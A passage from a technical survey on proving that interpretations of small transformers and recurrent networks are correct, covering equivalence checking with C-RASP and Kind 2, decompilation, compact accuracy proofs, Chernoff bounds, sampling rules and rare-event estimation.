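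The same work shows which limits make the problem decidable. With a maximum length N, the problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against N. A single run can confirm a counterexample, but probably no fast method can find one in every case. When running time is measured against the number of digits in N, which is exponentially smaller than N, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. With fixed-width arithmetic throughout and position encodings that repeat, a transformer that accepts anything accepts some input of at most exponential length, because some stretch of any longer accepted input can be removed without changing the answer.

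| Transformers | Inputs | Algorithm for emptiness? |
|---|---|---|
| any that a computer can run | up to a stated length | yes |
| all numbers rounded to a fixed width | every length | yes |
| two layers, exact sums inside attention | every length | no |
| two layers, order of tokens ignored | every length | no |
| attention only to top scores, logarithmic precision | every length | no |

Every real computer has finite memory, so only the first two rows matter for decidability. But the bounds that come from rounding can be too long to use, as GPT-2's are. A researcher who wants a usable proof for all lengths has to find something special about the particular network and interpretation, whether or not equivalence is decidable for the class.

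### What remains possible

Running two programs on every input in order of length eventually finds any disagreement between them, but no general rule exists for when to stop.

Similarly, no sound method, meaning one that never makes a mistake, can find a proof for every equivalent pair of C-RASP programs. If one could, running it alongside the search for a counterexample would settle every pair, which the theorem rules out. A sound method may still succeed on the pairs that researchers care about, and it often does when the programs are simple.

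### Induction over positions

A second program for balanced brackets keeps a height h, which starts at 0, rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one. It also keeps a flag f, which becomes true when h first goes negative and stays true. The program accepts if h is 0 and f is false. We want to prove that it matches the C-RASP program on every string.

A proof by induction has two parts. The base case shows that a claim is true at the start of a string. The inductive step shows that if the claim is true at one position, it is also true at the next, whichever symbol comes next. Together they prove the claim for every position of every string.

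The induction step fails for the obvious claim, that the two programs give the same answer. Suppose that L = 5, R = 3, #V = 0, h = 1 and f is false, so both programs reject. After a closing bracket, L is 5 and R is 4, so the C-RASP program still rejects, but h is 0, so the other program accepts. No actual string leads to the starting values, since h should be 2, but the step has to work for every combination of values that satisfies the claim, including this one.

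The remedy is to prove a stronger claim that excludes the impossible values. Such a claim is called an invariant:

$$h = L - R, \qquad f \text{ is true exactly when } \#V > 0$$

At the start, all the counts are 0 and f is false, so the invariant holds. An opening bracket raises both h and L by 1, and a closing bracket lowers h by 1 and raises R by 1, so h still equals L − R. V is true exactly when L − R is negative, so #V first becomes positive at the position where f becomes true. The invariant therefore holds at every position, and it implies that both programs accept the same strings.

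The difficult part of this proof is finding the invariant. After that, there are only two cases to check, one for each symbol. Each additional symbol in the vocabulary would add one case, whereas checking every string of length n takes $|\Sigma|^n$ runs.

A variant called k-induction sometimes makes this easier by assuming the claim at k positions in a row. Write p(i) for "the claim is true at position i". The base case checks p(1) to p(k) on every input, and the step is

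$$p(i) \wedge p(i+1) \wedge \dots \wedge p(i+k-1) \;\Rightarrow\; p(i+k)$$

Ordinary induction can't prove the claim "#V is never negative, and D is true only at a closing bracket". It fails on the values L = 2, R = 3 and #V = 0, because an opening bracket then makes L equal to R while #V is still 0, so D becomes true. These values are impossible, since V is true when L is 2 and R is 3, so #V should be at least 1. But a solver that looks back only one position can't rule them out, because it doesn't check how #V got its value. With k = 2, the solver also assumes that #V wasn't negative one position earlier. #V must then have risen to at least 1 when L was 2 and R was 3, so D stays false at the opening bracket and the step succeeds.

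The base case of k-induction is a bounded proof up to length k, and the step extends it to every length. For this claim, checking all strings of up to two brackets is enough. But no k is large enough to prove that the two bracket programs give the same answer. The step can start with h one too low, and both programs can then reject for k positions before they differ, so that proof needs the invariant.

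### Automatic proofs with Lustre and Kind 2

Jiang and colleagues automate such proofs with tools for Lustre, a language for embedded controllers. Each Lustre variable is a stream with one value per time step, and a rule can refer to the previous value. A C-RASP count becomes a running total that increases by 1 at each step where its condition is true. Jiang and colleagues combine two C-RASP programs into one Lustre program that gives both the same input and requires their answers to agree when the input ends.

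Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, then looks for a proof using SMT solvers, k-induction and an automatic search for invariants. It can return a proof that the two programs agree on strings of every length, or a string on which they disagree, but it may also run out of time. C-RASP suits these solvers better than attention does, because its rules never multiply two unknowns.

The main experiment tests Kind 2 together with a random local search. The researchers start from a program for a known language and look for a smaller equivalent one. The search proposes a candidate, and Kind 2 compares it with the original. If the two differ, the process adds the counterexample to the examples that guide the next search. With a limit of 300 seconds per language, the process finished on 15 of 18 languages. The table gives a selection of the results.

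| Language | Rounds | Search | Kind 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an even number of a's and nothing else | 4 | 1.0 s | 10.0 s |
| majority | 9 | 4.8 s | 19.9 s |
| balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 s | 41.7 s |
| n a's, then n b's, then n c's | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |
| brackets nested at most two deep | 27 | 63.9 s | 90.8 s |
| brackets nested at most three deep | 12 | unfinished | unfinished |
| brackets nested at most 12 deep | 22 | unfinished | unfinished |
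| 12 symbols in a given order, gaps allowed | 20 | unfinished | unfinished |

Kind 2 took between 10 and 91 seconds in total for each language that finished, or about two to four seconds a round. That is fast for proofs that cover every length, although the programs have only a handful of rules. In the three failures, Kind 2 may have failed to find a proof, or the search may have run out of time before proposing a correct program. The reported figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

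In a harder task, the process was given labelled examples and a partial specification. It had to find a program that fits all the examples and accepts only strings that the specification allows. The process finished on 11 of the 18 languages. The failures included balanced brackets, on which it had succeeded in the first task.

The results also show why proofs are worth having, since an incorrect program can pass every test in a test set. When the search used only examples, its program for brackets nested at most two deep was right on all 200 test strings but wrong on two of the 800 training strings.

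A proof of equivalence can't correct a mistake in the specification. Jiang and colleagues describe one of their languages as the strings that contain at least one a, but the program they print for it counts b's. Kind 2 could correctly prove another program equivalent to this one, and that program would have the same error.

### From the trained network to the program

These proofs compare two programs. Jiang and colleagues build their C-RASP programs directly from examples rather than extracting them from a transformer. They call C-RASP an interpretable surrogate for transformers, but someone still has to prove that the surrogate matches the network.

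For comparison, they trained transformers on many of the same languages that the verified programs handle. For brackets nested at most two deep, the transformers' accuracy was 82.5% on lengths up to 50 and 66.8% on lengths 101 to 150. For strings that repeat "ab", it fell from 98.1% to 90.9%. The verified programs are correct at all of these lengths, so they can't be exact interpretations of these networks.

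Huang and colleagues decompile trained transformers into programs. They first translate the network exactly into a program in D-RASP, their target language, which is possible if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation without changing the network's output. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent symbol, a one-layer network with four heads gives a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer gives one of 16,201,616 lines.

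They then remove every line that has little effect on the output and try to replace the learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the matching token". Both of these programs shrink to three lines. The pruned program no longer has to match the network exactly, only on 90% of random inputs up to length 150. A single differing prediction in an input counts as a mismatch.

By this standard, decompilation succeeded on the eight algorithmic tasks where the networks stayed accurate beyond their training lengths, and failed on the three where they didn't. Networks also stayed accurate on longer inputs for 14 of 17 formal languages. Decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the remaining three. This is good evidence that networks that stay accurate on longer inputs often run short programs. But a 90% match on samples is much weaker than the exact agreement that Kind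 2 proves between programs.

The program extracted for brackets nested at most four deep shows what is still missing. It has one attention operation, which gives equal weight to every token and so computes the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. A learned function then turns these fractions into the set of symbols allowed next. Huang and colleagues read this function as a threshold rule:

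- an opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four brackets are open;
- a closing bracket is allowed if at least one is open;
- the string may end if none is open.

They illustrate this reading with 11 sample inputs. The function is a small neural network, and nobody has proved that it follows the rule. The start marker occurs once, so its fraction is 1/n, and the function uses this fraction as the unit for measuring the difference between the two kinds of bracket. One bracket more or less changes the difference by only 1/n, which is less than 0.7% at length 150 and shrinks as inputs get longer. A learned function that is precise enough at length 150 could easily fail to distinguish four open brackets from five on a much longer input.

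An equivalence proof would also have to state which set of strings it covers. Huang and colleagues trained and tested these networks only on valid strings. The threshold rule allows the invalid string `][` to end, because by its count no bracket is open. The C-RASP program for balanced brackets rejects this string because it records the violation at the first position. The two programs therefore agree on valid strings but not on all strings.

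In principle, someone could connect the two lines of work. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs define the same functions as C-RASP if they round their results, restrict their attention parameters to certain values and don't use positions. Someone could then translate a decompiled program of this kind into Lustre and check it with Kind 2. Neither group has done this, and the result would still depend on the 90% match between program and network. Starting from the program before pruning would avoid the mismatch when the linear replacement is exact, but that program can have millions of lines even for small networks.

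### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are a more natural subject for induction, because they update their fixed-size vector h with the same function f at every token:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The invariant only has to describe which values of h can occur together with which states of the interpretation. The inductive step requires checking one update for each symbol, whatever the length of the input.

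For example, suppose a network keeps a single number h that starts at 0. At each symbol it multiplies h by 0.2, then adds 1 for an a or subtracts 1 for a b. It answers "a" if the result is positive. The interpretation is "names the last symbol", and a suitable invariant is that h lies between −1.25 and 1.25. After the multiplication, h lies between −0.25 and 0.25. An a then brings it to between 0.75 and 1.25, and a b to between −1.25 and −0.75. Both ranges are within the invariant's bounds and give the right answer, which proves the interpretation for inputs of every length. Small rounding errors wouldn't change the answer, because h is at least 0.75 away from 0 after each symbol.

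In a transformer, the memory that an invariant must describe grows with the input. C-RASP avoids this by replacing the past with a fixed list of counters, which is why Kind 2 can handle it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network by having the network classify chosen strings. They compare the automaton with a coarse division of the network's vectors into regions and use any disagreement to correct the automaton or the division. The method found errors in networks with perfect accuracy on their training and test sets. Finding no disagreement does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent, because a region can contain vectors that lead to different classifications after further input.

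*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) turns recurrent networks into Python code. The method converts a network's vectors into whole numbers or bits, then searches for a formula that describes the update. It worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The conversion supplies a candidate invariant because it specifies which vectors stand for which state of the program.

Some recurrent networks don't allow such a proof. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary recurrent language model with one hidden layer and ReLU activations matches a given probabilistic automaton. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. With a fixed number of bits, the question becomes decidable because the network has finitely many states, though usually far too many to list.

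## Guarantees about average accuracy and about sampled inputs

An average largest-number model gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, so no proof can show that it always outputs the largest number. But it may be possible to prove that the model is right on at least 95% of inputs. Such a guarantee can cover models and input lengths for which an exact claim about every input is false or takes too much computation to check.

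### A proved minimum for accuracy

Gross and colleagues introduced a method for proving such claims, called compact proofs. The theorem has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,d(M,x) = P(x)\,\big] \;\ge\; b$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over inputs and b is the proved minimum. In their main experiment, $\mathcal{D}$ gives equal probability to every sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63, and P is "largest number". The same template works for other scores, such as the average loss.

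Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that reads a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, written once, that C never returns more than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on a particular model completes the proof for that model. The record of this run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the researchers measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

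A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but uninformative lower bound on the model's accuracy, called a vacuous bound. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$ operations. The aim is to use an interpretation of the model to prove a bound close to the exact accuracy with far less computation.

The mathematical argument assumes exact real arithmetic, but C runs in floating point. A complete theorem about the deployed model would therefore also need a bound on rounding errors. Gross and colleagues leave this difference to future work.

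### Checking only the extreme inputs

The first shortcut relies on a property of models with one attention layer. Let y be the largest number in the input and k a wrong answer. Each token x pushes the model towards k and away from y by

$$z_k(x) = w(x)\,\big(u_k(x) - u_y(x)\big)$$

Here w(x) is the token's attention weight before scaling, and $u_k(x)$ is how much copying x adds to the logit of k. (The small contribution of the direct path fits into u as well.) If we ignore positions and keep the final token fixed, the model prefers k to y exactly when

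$$\sum_i z_k(x_i) > 0$$

Each token adds a separate term to this sum. So if the model is right on the inputs (12, 12, 63, 5) and (40, 40, 63, 5), it must also be right on (12, 40, 63, 5), because one of the first two inputs repeats the more harmful of 12 and 40, and two copies of that token do at least as much harm as one of each.

So C needs to check only inputs that combine the largest number, the final number and copies of one other number. There are about 87,000 combinations, and for each one C tries the possible numbers of copies and uses the least favourable order. This proof is called cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and proves an average accuracy of 95.31% across the 151 models.

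### Bounding the parts separately

To run in less than cubic time, C can't process three numbers together, so it bounds the attention scores, the copying and the direct path separately and assumes that their worst cases coincide. For the copying, C groups all numbers that are smaller than the largest by at least a chosen gap, and uses the worst copying in the group for each of them.

Numbers close to the largest don't fit into such a group, and C counts the inputs that contain them as wrong. For example, if the required gap is two, C counts as wrong every input that contains both the largest number and the number just below it, which is 6.1% of all inputs. A gap of three raises this to 11.9%.

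More of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the calculation contributes 10 when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another contributes within 1 of 0 when it is even and within 1 of 10 when it is odd. The total is never below 9. But if C minimises each part separately, it gets 0 and −1, for a total of −1. The researchers fix this by moving the second part's average (0 or 10) into the first part before minimising. The first part is then always 10, what remains of the second is at least −1, and C gets the correct minimum of 9. In the real models, this step raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

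The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only the extreme inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
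| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Simplify both still further | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof offers the best trade-off here between computation and guaranteed accuracy. Going from $2^{25}$ to $2^{21}$ operations cuts computation by a factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. The simplifications in the last three rows barely reduce the number of operations at this size, partly because the researchers found no way to bound the copying part that takes less computation than multiplying out its matrices.

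### Why shorter proofs are looser

A shorter proof has to leave out more detail about the model, and C must use the worst case for whatever the proof omits. Gross and colleagues measure the remaining detail by counting the values that a proof takes from the model without explaining them. The count is about a billion for running every input, about 16,000 for the cubic proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shortest proofs.

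Among proofs of the same kind, models that fit the interpretation more closely get tighter bounds. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". That pattern is on average about 620 times stronger than the next one, but the ratio varies between models. In one group of these proofs, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in how much of the true accuracy C could prove. Across different kinds of proof the relationship reverses, because the proofs that rely most on the interpretation also leave out the most.

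Small errors weaken the accuracy bound most when they pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a strongest-pattern approximation of their product has only a small error. If C instead approximates each matrix before multiplying, and assumes the worst about how the errors combine, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound becomes vacuous. Similarly, ten thousand errors of 0.001 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show why the errors in this particular network cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

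### Longer inputs for compact proofs

The cubic proof is much more useful at input lengths where there are too many inputs to run them all. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer inputs, some with a vocabulary of 128.

| Length (vocabulary of 64) | Operations for the cubic proof | Proved accuracy | Accuracy by exhaustive run or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 99.92% |
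| 5 | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 99.90% |
| 10 | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 99.88% |
| 20 | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 99.5% |

At length 20, the proof took under two minutes, whereas running every input would take $2^{148}$ operations. This is strong evidence that an interpretation can make an otherwise impossible proof quick. But each row describes different models, so each theorem covers only one length.

### Later compact proofs

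The largest-number models have no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took the first step towards covering them. Their models add two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. They found that the 512 neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve:

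$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The curve's slope is at most 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the integral. C can calculate that limit without running the model on any input.

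For the nonlinear part of the neurons' calculation, the proved upper bounds on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four frequencies of the main model. The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds are non-vacuous because they are below 1, but they are more than nine times the actual errors. They apply to the neurons' approximation to the integral, not to the model's accuracy, which can be measured directly by running all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

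*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee about accuracy. Its networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. A program uses the interpretation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. This network is so symmetrical that running it once gives the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest logit for every input. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every input where the margin is larger than this bound.

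The researchers trained 100 networks, all of them perfectly accurate. The program took 0.75 seconds per network, while running the network on every input took 2.20 seconds. It proved a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but the bound was close to 0% for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks with bounds near 0% lacked part of the structure that the interpretation describes. An earlier interpretation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time.

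The low bounds thus helped to show that an interpretation didn't fit. But Wu and colleagues are right to treat a low bound as weak evidence against an interpretation, because turning an informal description into a proof may lower the bound. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an interpretation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

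Accuracy without a short proof is not evidence about a network's mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that track with 100% accuracy whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in the remaining network.

The most ambitious successor is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a trained dictionary of features that reconstructs a model's internal activations at many layers at once. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a compact proof. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the error bound after layer l, $K_l$ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ the new error that the layer adds.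 Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. Much of the error added at each layer arises when several features act on the same neuron, because the proof approximates each neuron by its strongest feature alone. In a standard crosscoder for a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature carried only 30% of the neuron's total input. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%.

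The resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. So two years after the first compact proofs, the method still gives useful accuracy guarantees only for very small networks on artificial tasks.

### Bounding the probability of an untypical input

Compact proofs use the worst case for each group of inputs. For long random inputs, it can be better to prove that harmful combinations are rare. This approach again starts with the sum of the terms $z_k(x_i)$. An input is typical if this sum is at or below zero for every wrong answer k, which means the model can't prefer a wrong answer to the right one, though the two may tie. The proof then bounds the probability of drawing an input that isn't typical.

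A Chernoff bound does this for any positive number λ:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i z_k(x_i) > 0\Big] = \Pr\Big[e^{\lambda \sum_i z_k(x_i)} > 1\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda \sum_i z_k(x_i)}\Big] = \prod_i \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda z_k(x_i)}\Big]$$

The inequality holds because a positive quantity that exceeds 1 with probability p must average at least p. The last step assumes that the tokens are independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. This step replaces a calculation over all $V^n$ inputs with n averages over the vocabulary, and a computer can search for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

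The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, but its terms depend on which number is the largest. Fixing the largest number makes the tokens dependent, because at least one of them must equal it. The calculation therefore splits the inputs by the positions at which the largest number occurs. The other tokens are then independent draws from the smaller numbers. The attention scores also depend on the final token, so the calculation treats each final token separately. It uses a worst-case constant for the effect of positions on the logits. Adding the bounds for all the wrong answers gives an upper bound on the total probability of an error.

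The idealised head copies cleanly and gives a 63 about 3.44 times the weight of a 62. When 63 is compared with the wrong answer 62, each 62 in the input adds 1 to the sum, each 63 subtracts 3.44, and other numbers contribute nothing. For inputs of 20 numbers with exactly one 63, the head prefers 62 if at least four of the other 19 numbers are 62s, which has a probability of about 0.02%. The Chernoff bound with λ = 2.6 is about 0.4%, which is 20 times too high but still useful, and it can be computed without listing the inputs.

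At length 3,000, an input almost certainly contains many 63s. With λ = 0.28, the average for one token is 0.9954, and the product of 3,000 of these is less than one in a million. The head is therefore almost always right on long random inputs, and the average guarantee gets stronger with length. The exact claim is still false, because exceptions such as a run of 62s followed by one 63 exist at every length from five upwards.

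This result depends heavily on the assumption that the numbers are drawn independently. If they come in runs of 100 identical values, as readings from a slow sensor might, an input of 3,000 numbers contains only 30 independent draws, and the bound rises from one in a million to 87%. Words in a sentence also depend on one another, so the bound doesn't apply to ordinary text.

### Clean tests and the 3/n rule

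Random testing needs no interpretation of the network at all. If the network errs on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of n independent tests without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n clean tests, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 2,000 clean tests, that bound is 0.15%. The confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the true error rate were above 0.15%, a tester would see 2,000 clean results less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

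The rule requires the tester to choose n beforehand and draw the inputs independently from the distribution the claim is about. Two thousand prompts made from 20 originals by changing a name are not 2,000 independent tests. If one test fails, the rule no longer applies, and the corresponding limit is about 4.7/n, or 0.24% for 2,000 tests.

It is hard to improve on sampling when the claim is only about average accuracy. The cubic proof at length four shows that the average error rate is at most 4.7%. About 64 random tests without an error support the same bound for one model with 95% confidence, and 2,000 support a bound 30 times lower. Unlike random tests of accuracy, the compact proof carries no 5% risk of a false bound, and it provides evidence that the interpretation is right.

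Determining whether a rate lies just above or just below a threshold takes many samples. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC, which also funded Gross and colleagues' work), describes a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough argument leads to an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 samples, and halving the difference quadruples that number. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports the same inverse-square pattern in audits of 66 claims about circuits in language models.

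### The guarantees compared

| | Bounded equivalence | Compact proof | Chernoff bound | n clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | every input up to length N | the average over a stated distribution | the average over random inputs of a given length | the average over the distribution sampled |
| What it assumes | the proof models the network's arithmetic correctly | the same, and that the distribution is the relevant one | the same again, and that tokens are independent | independent draws from the relevant distribution |
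| Effect of one adversarial input | refutes the claim | none, unless the claim is 100% accuracy | none, if the input is rare enough | none if found outside the sample; a higher limit if it is one of the n tests |
| Lengths outside the distribution | no claim | no claim | no claim until someone recalculates the bound for that length | no claim |

A strong enough guarantee about average accuracy implies bounded equivalence. With 16,777,216 equally likely inputs, one error lowers the accuracy by about 0.000006 percentage points, so a proof that the error rate is below that amount rules out every error. Sampling isn't a sensible way to show this, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 50 million random tests without an error. That is three times as many tests as checking every input once, and the result would still hold only with 95% confidence.

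### Rules that work on typical inputs

The best argument for average guarantees is that they suit the networks that training produces. Training rewards a network for being right on inputs that are common in training, and has almost no effect on how it handles inputs that almost never appear. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is between 35 and 65 more than 99.8% of the time. A network trained on such sequences could learn to count heads correctly within that range and fail outside it. The description "counts the heads" would then be false as a claim of exact equivalence, but correct for almost all sequences of fair tosses.

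A researcher who requires exact equivalence has to reject that description or extend it to cover every exception. The extended version may be hardly shorter than the network. For example, an exact description of the idealised largest-number head needs 64 separate weights. An average guarantee lets a researcher keep the readable rule and state how often it fails.

### When the rare inputs matter

An average guarantee can tell us very little if the inputs in use are distributed differently from the theorem's distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as under $\mathcal{D}$, the error rate in use is at most c times the rate under $\mathcal{D}$. With a proved rate of 0.15%, this bound is 1.5% for c = 10, but 150% for c = 1,000, which is uninformative. If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over 16,777,216 inputs and someone deliberately chooses a single bad one, c is 16,777,216.

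Gross and colleagues point out that compact proofs offer some protection when the distribution of inputs changes. Their programs bound the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, so anyone who knows how often each group occurs in use can recalculate the bound on overall accuracy. If a program proves that the model is right on every input in a group, that holds for any distribution. But an adversary would choose inputs from the other groups, for which the proven minimum accuracy is often zero.

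Wu and Hilton (2024) point out more generally, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, that a shift in the inputs can make rare failures much more likely. Random tests are also a poor way to find such failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion inputs takes three billion random tests without a failure, and a system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail about once a day.

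Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating such small probabilities in small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs likely to cause the rare output, and weights each one by its probability under $\mathcal{D}$ divided by its probability under the search. The other method fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and extrapolates to the rare cases. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

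*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method it examines splits each internal activation vector into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then recombines parts from different samples, so a thousand samples give a million combinations. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but the way the vectors are prepared guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property. As with the Chernoff bound, dependence between the parts can make the result wrong, and this method gives only an estimate, with no proved limit on its error.

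ARC hopes to use a network's structure to estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network itself, that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. These explanations needn't be readable by people, and the estimates are not proofs. Gross and colleagues suggest that a similar move away from worst-case assumptions might address compounding errors.

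So far, the evidence for this programme comes from simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does what its title describes for wide, untrained networks. Trained networks are harder, even tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases, because most of them still lack a full explanation. One of the tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton said that matching the accuracy of sampling without using samples can be surprisingly difficult for models of this size.

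## Bounded proofs about components of language models

An attention head in the middle of a language model receives vectors that earlier layers have computed from the tokens, so a claim about its behavior on token sequences covers the head together with everything before it. For example, the interpretation "copies the type of the opening quotation mark" can be true of a head even if the model picks the wrong closing mark, because an earlier layer may have mislabelled the opening mark.

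### When claims about components combine

Suppose a network applies components 1 to L in order, and let $h_i(x)$ be the vectors after component i on input x. The interpretation assigns a program step $P_i$ to each component. It also needs a translation $\alpha_i$ that reads the program's variables off the vectors, for example "if the number in this direction is positive, the mark is double". The claim about component i is

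$$\forall x \in D:\quad \alpha_i(h_i(x)) = P_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(h_{i-1}(x))\big)$$

Running the component and then translating its output must give the same result as translating its input and then running the program step. If this holds for every component, induction over the layers proves that the whole program matches the whole network on D.

The vectors in each claim come from the earlier components, so retraining component 2 can invalidate a proof about component 7 even if component 7 hasn't changed. A researcher can remove this dependence by proving the claim for every vector in some region. A second proof must then show that the earlier components never produce a vector outside that region. The first proof will also usually have to cover many vectors that no input produces.

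If the claim about component $i$ fails on a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of D, the whole program is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_L$, because it must be right on every input where no claim fails. For example, if twelve claims each fail on a different 1% of inputs, the program can be wrong on 12%. When the errors are distances between vectors, later layers can also magnify them, as in the compact proofs built from crosscoders.

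Showing that the program step can replace the component requires more, because the program's result must be converted back into a vector, which carries only what the program represents. If the original vector also carried the language of the quotation, later layers lose that information. Testing replacements one at a time can also miss errors. Suppose two heads both copy the type of the mark. Replacing either one with a program that writes nothing changes none of the model's decisions, but replacing both reduces its accuracy to chance. The sum of errors is a valid bound only if the researcher replaces component 1, then components 1 and 2 together, and so on, counting the decisions that change at each stage.

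Anyone who studies a circuit also has to choose what the rest of the network outputs. A common choice is zero, which critics call arbitrary because the network may never produce zeros there. Hadad and colleagues prove a more demanding property for image models. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's when the remaining components take any values they can produce on a continuous region of images. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network and run a neural-network verifier on the combined network. Nobody seems to have proved the same property for a language model of GPT-2's size.

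### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's single-author preprint on verifiable transformers, released in July 2026 with public code, contains the most complete bounded proof so far about part of a language model. It reduces the dependence on other layers by choosing circuits that run from the tokens to the logits. A circuit $C_E$ keeps a set E of edges, which are connections between components, and sets the contribution of every other edge to zero. The preprint defines four properties over a declared domain D.

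| Property | Formal claim |
|---|---|
| Projected functional equivalence: the circuit and the program P make the same decision | $\forall x \in D:\ d_T(C_E,x) = P(x)$ |
| Task-relevant invariance: inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways (relation R) get the same decision | whenever $R(x,x')$ holds for two inputs in D, $d_T(C_E,x') = d_T(C_E,x)$ |
| Edge necessity: deleting any one edge changes at least one decision | $\forall e \in E\ \exists x \in D:\ d_T(C_E,x) \ne d_T(C_{E \setminus \{e\}},x)$ |
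| Final-residual robustness: small changes to the last vector before the logits leave the decision alone | $\forall x \in D,\ \lVert\eta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon:\ G_T(r_E(x)+\eta) = G_T(r_E(x))$ |

In the last row, $r_E(x)$ is that last vector, $G_T$ turns it into a decision, and η is a change of at most ε in each component.

If P's output doesn't depend on the words inside the quotation marks and the circuit matches P on all of D, then the circuit's decisions on D don't depend on those words either, so invariance needs no separate proof.

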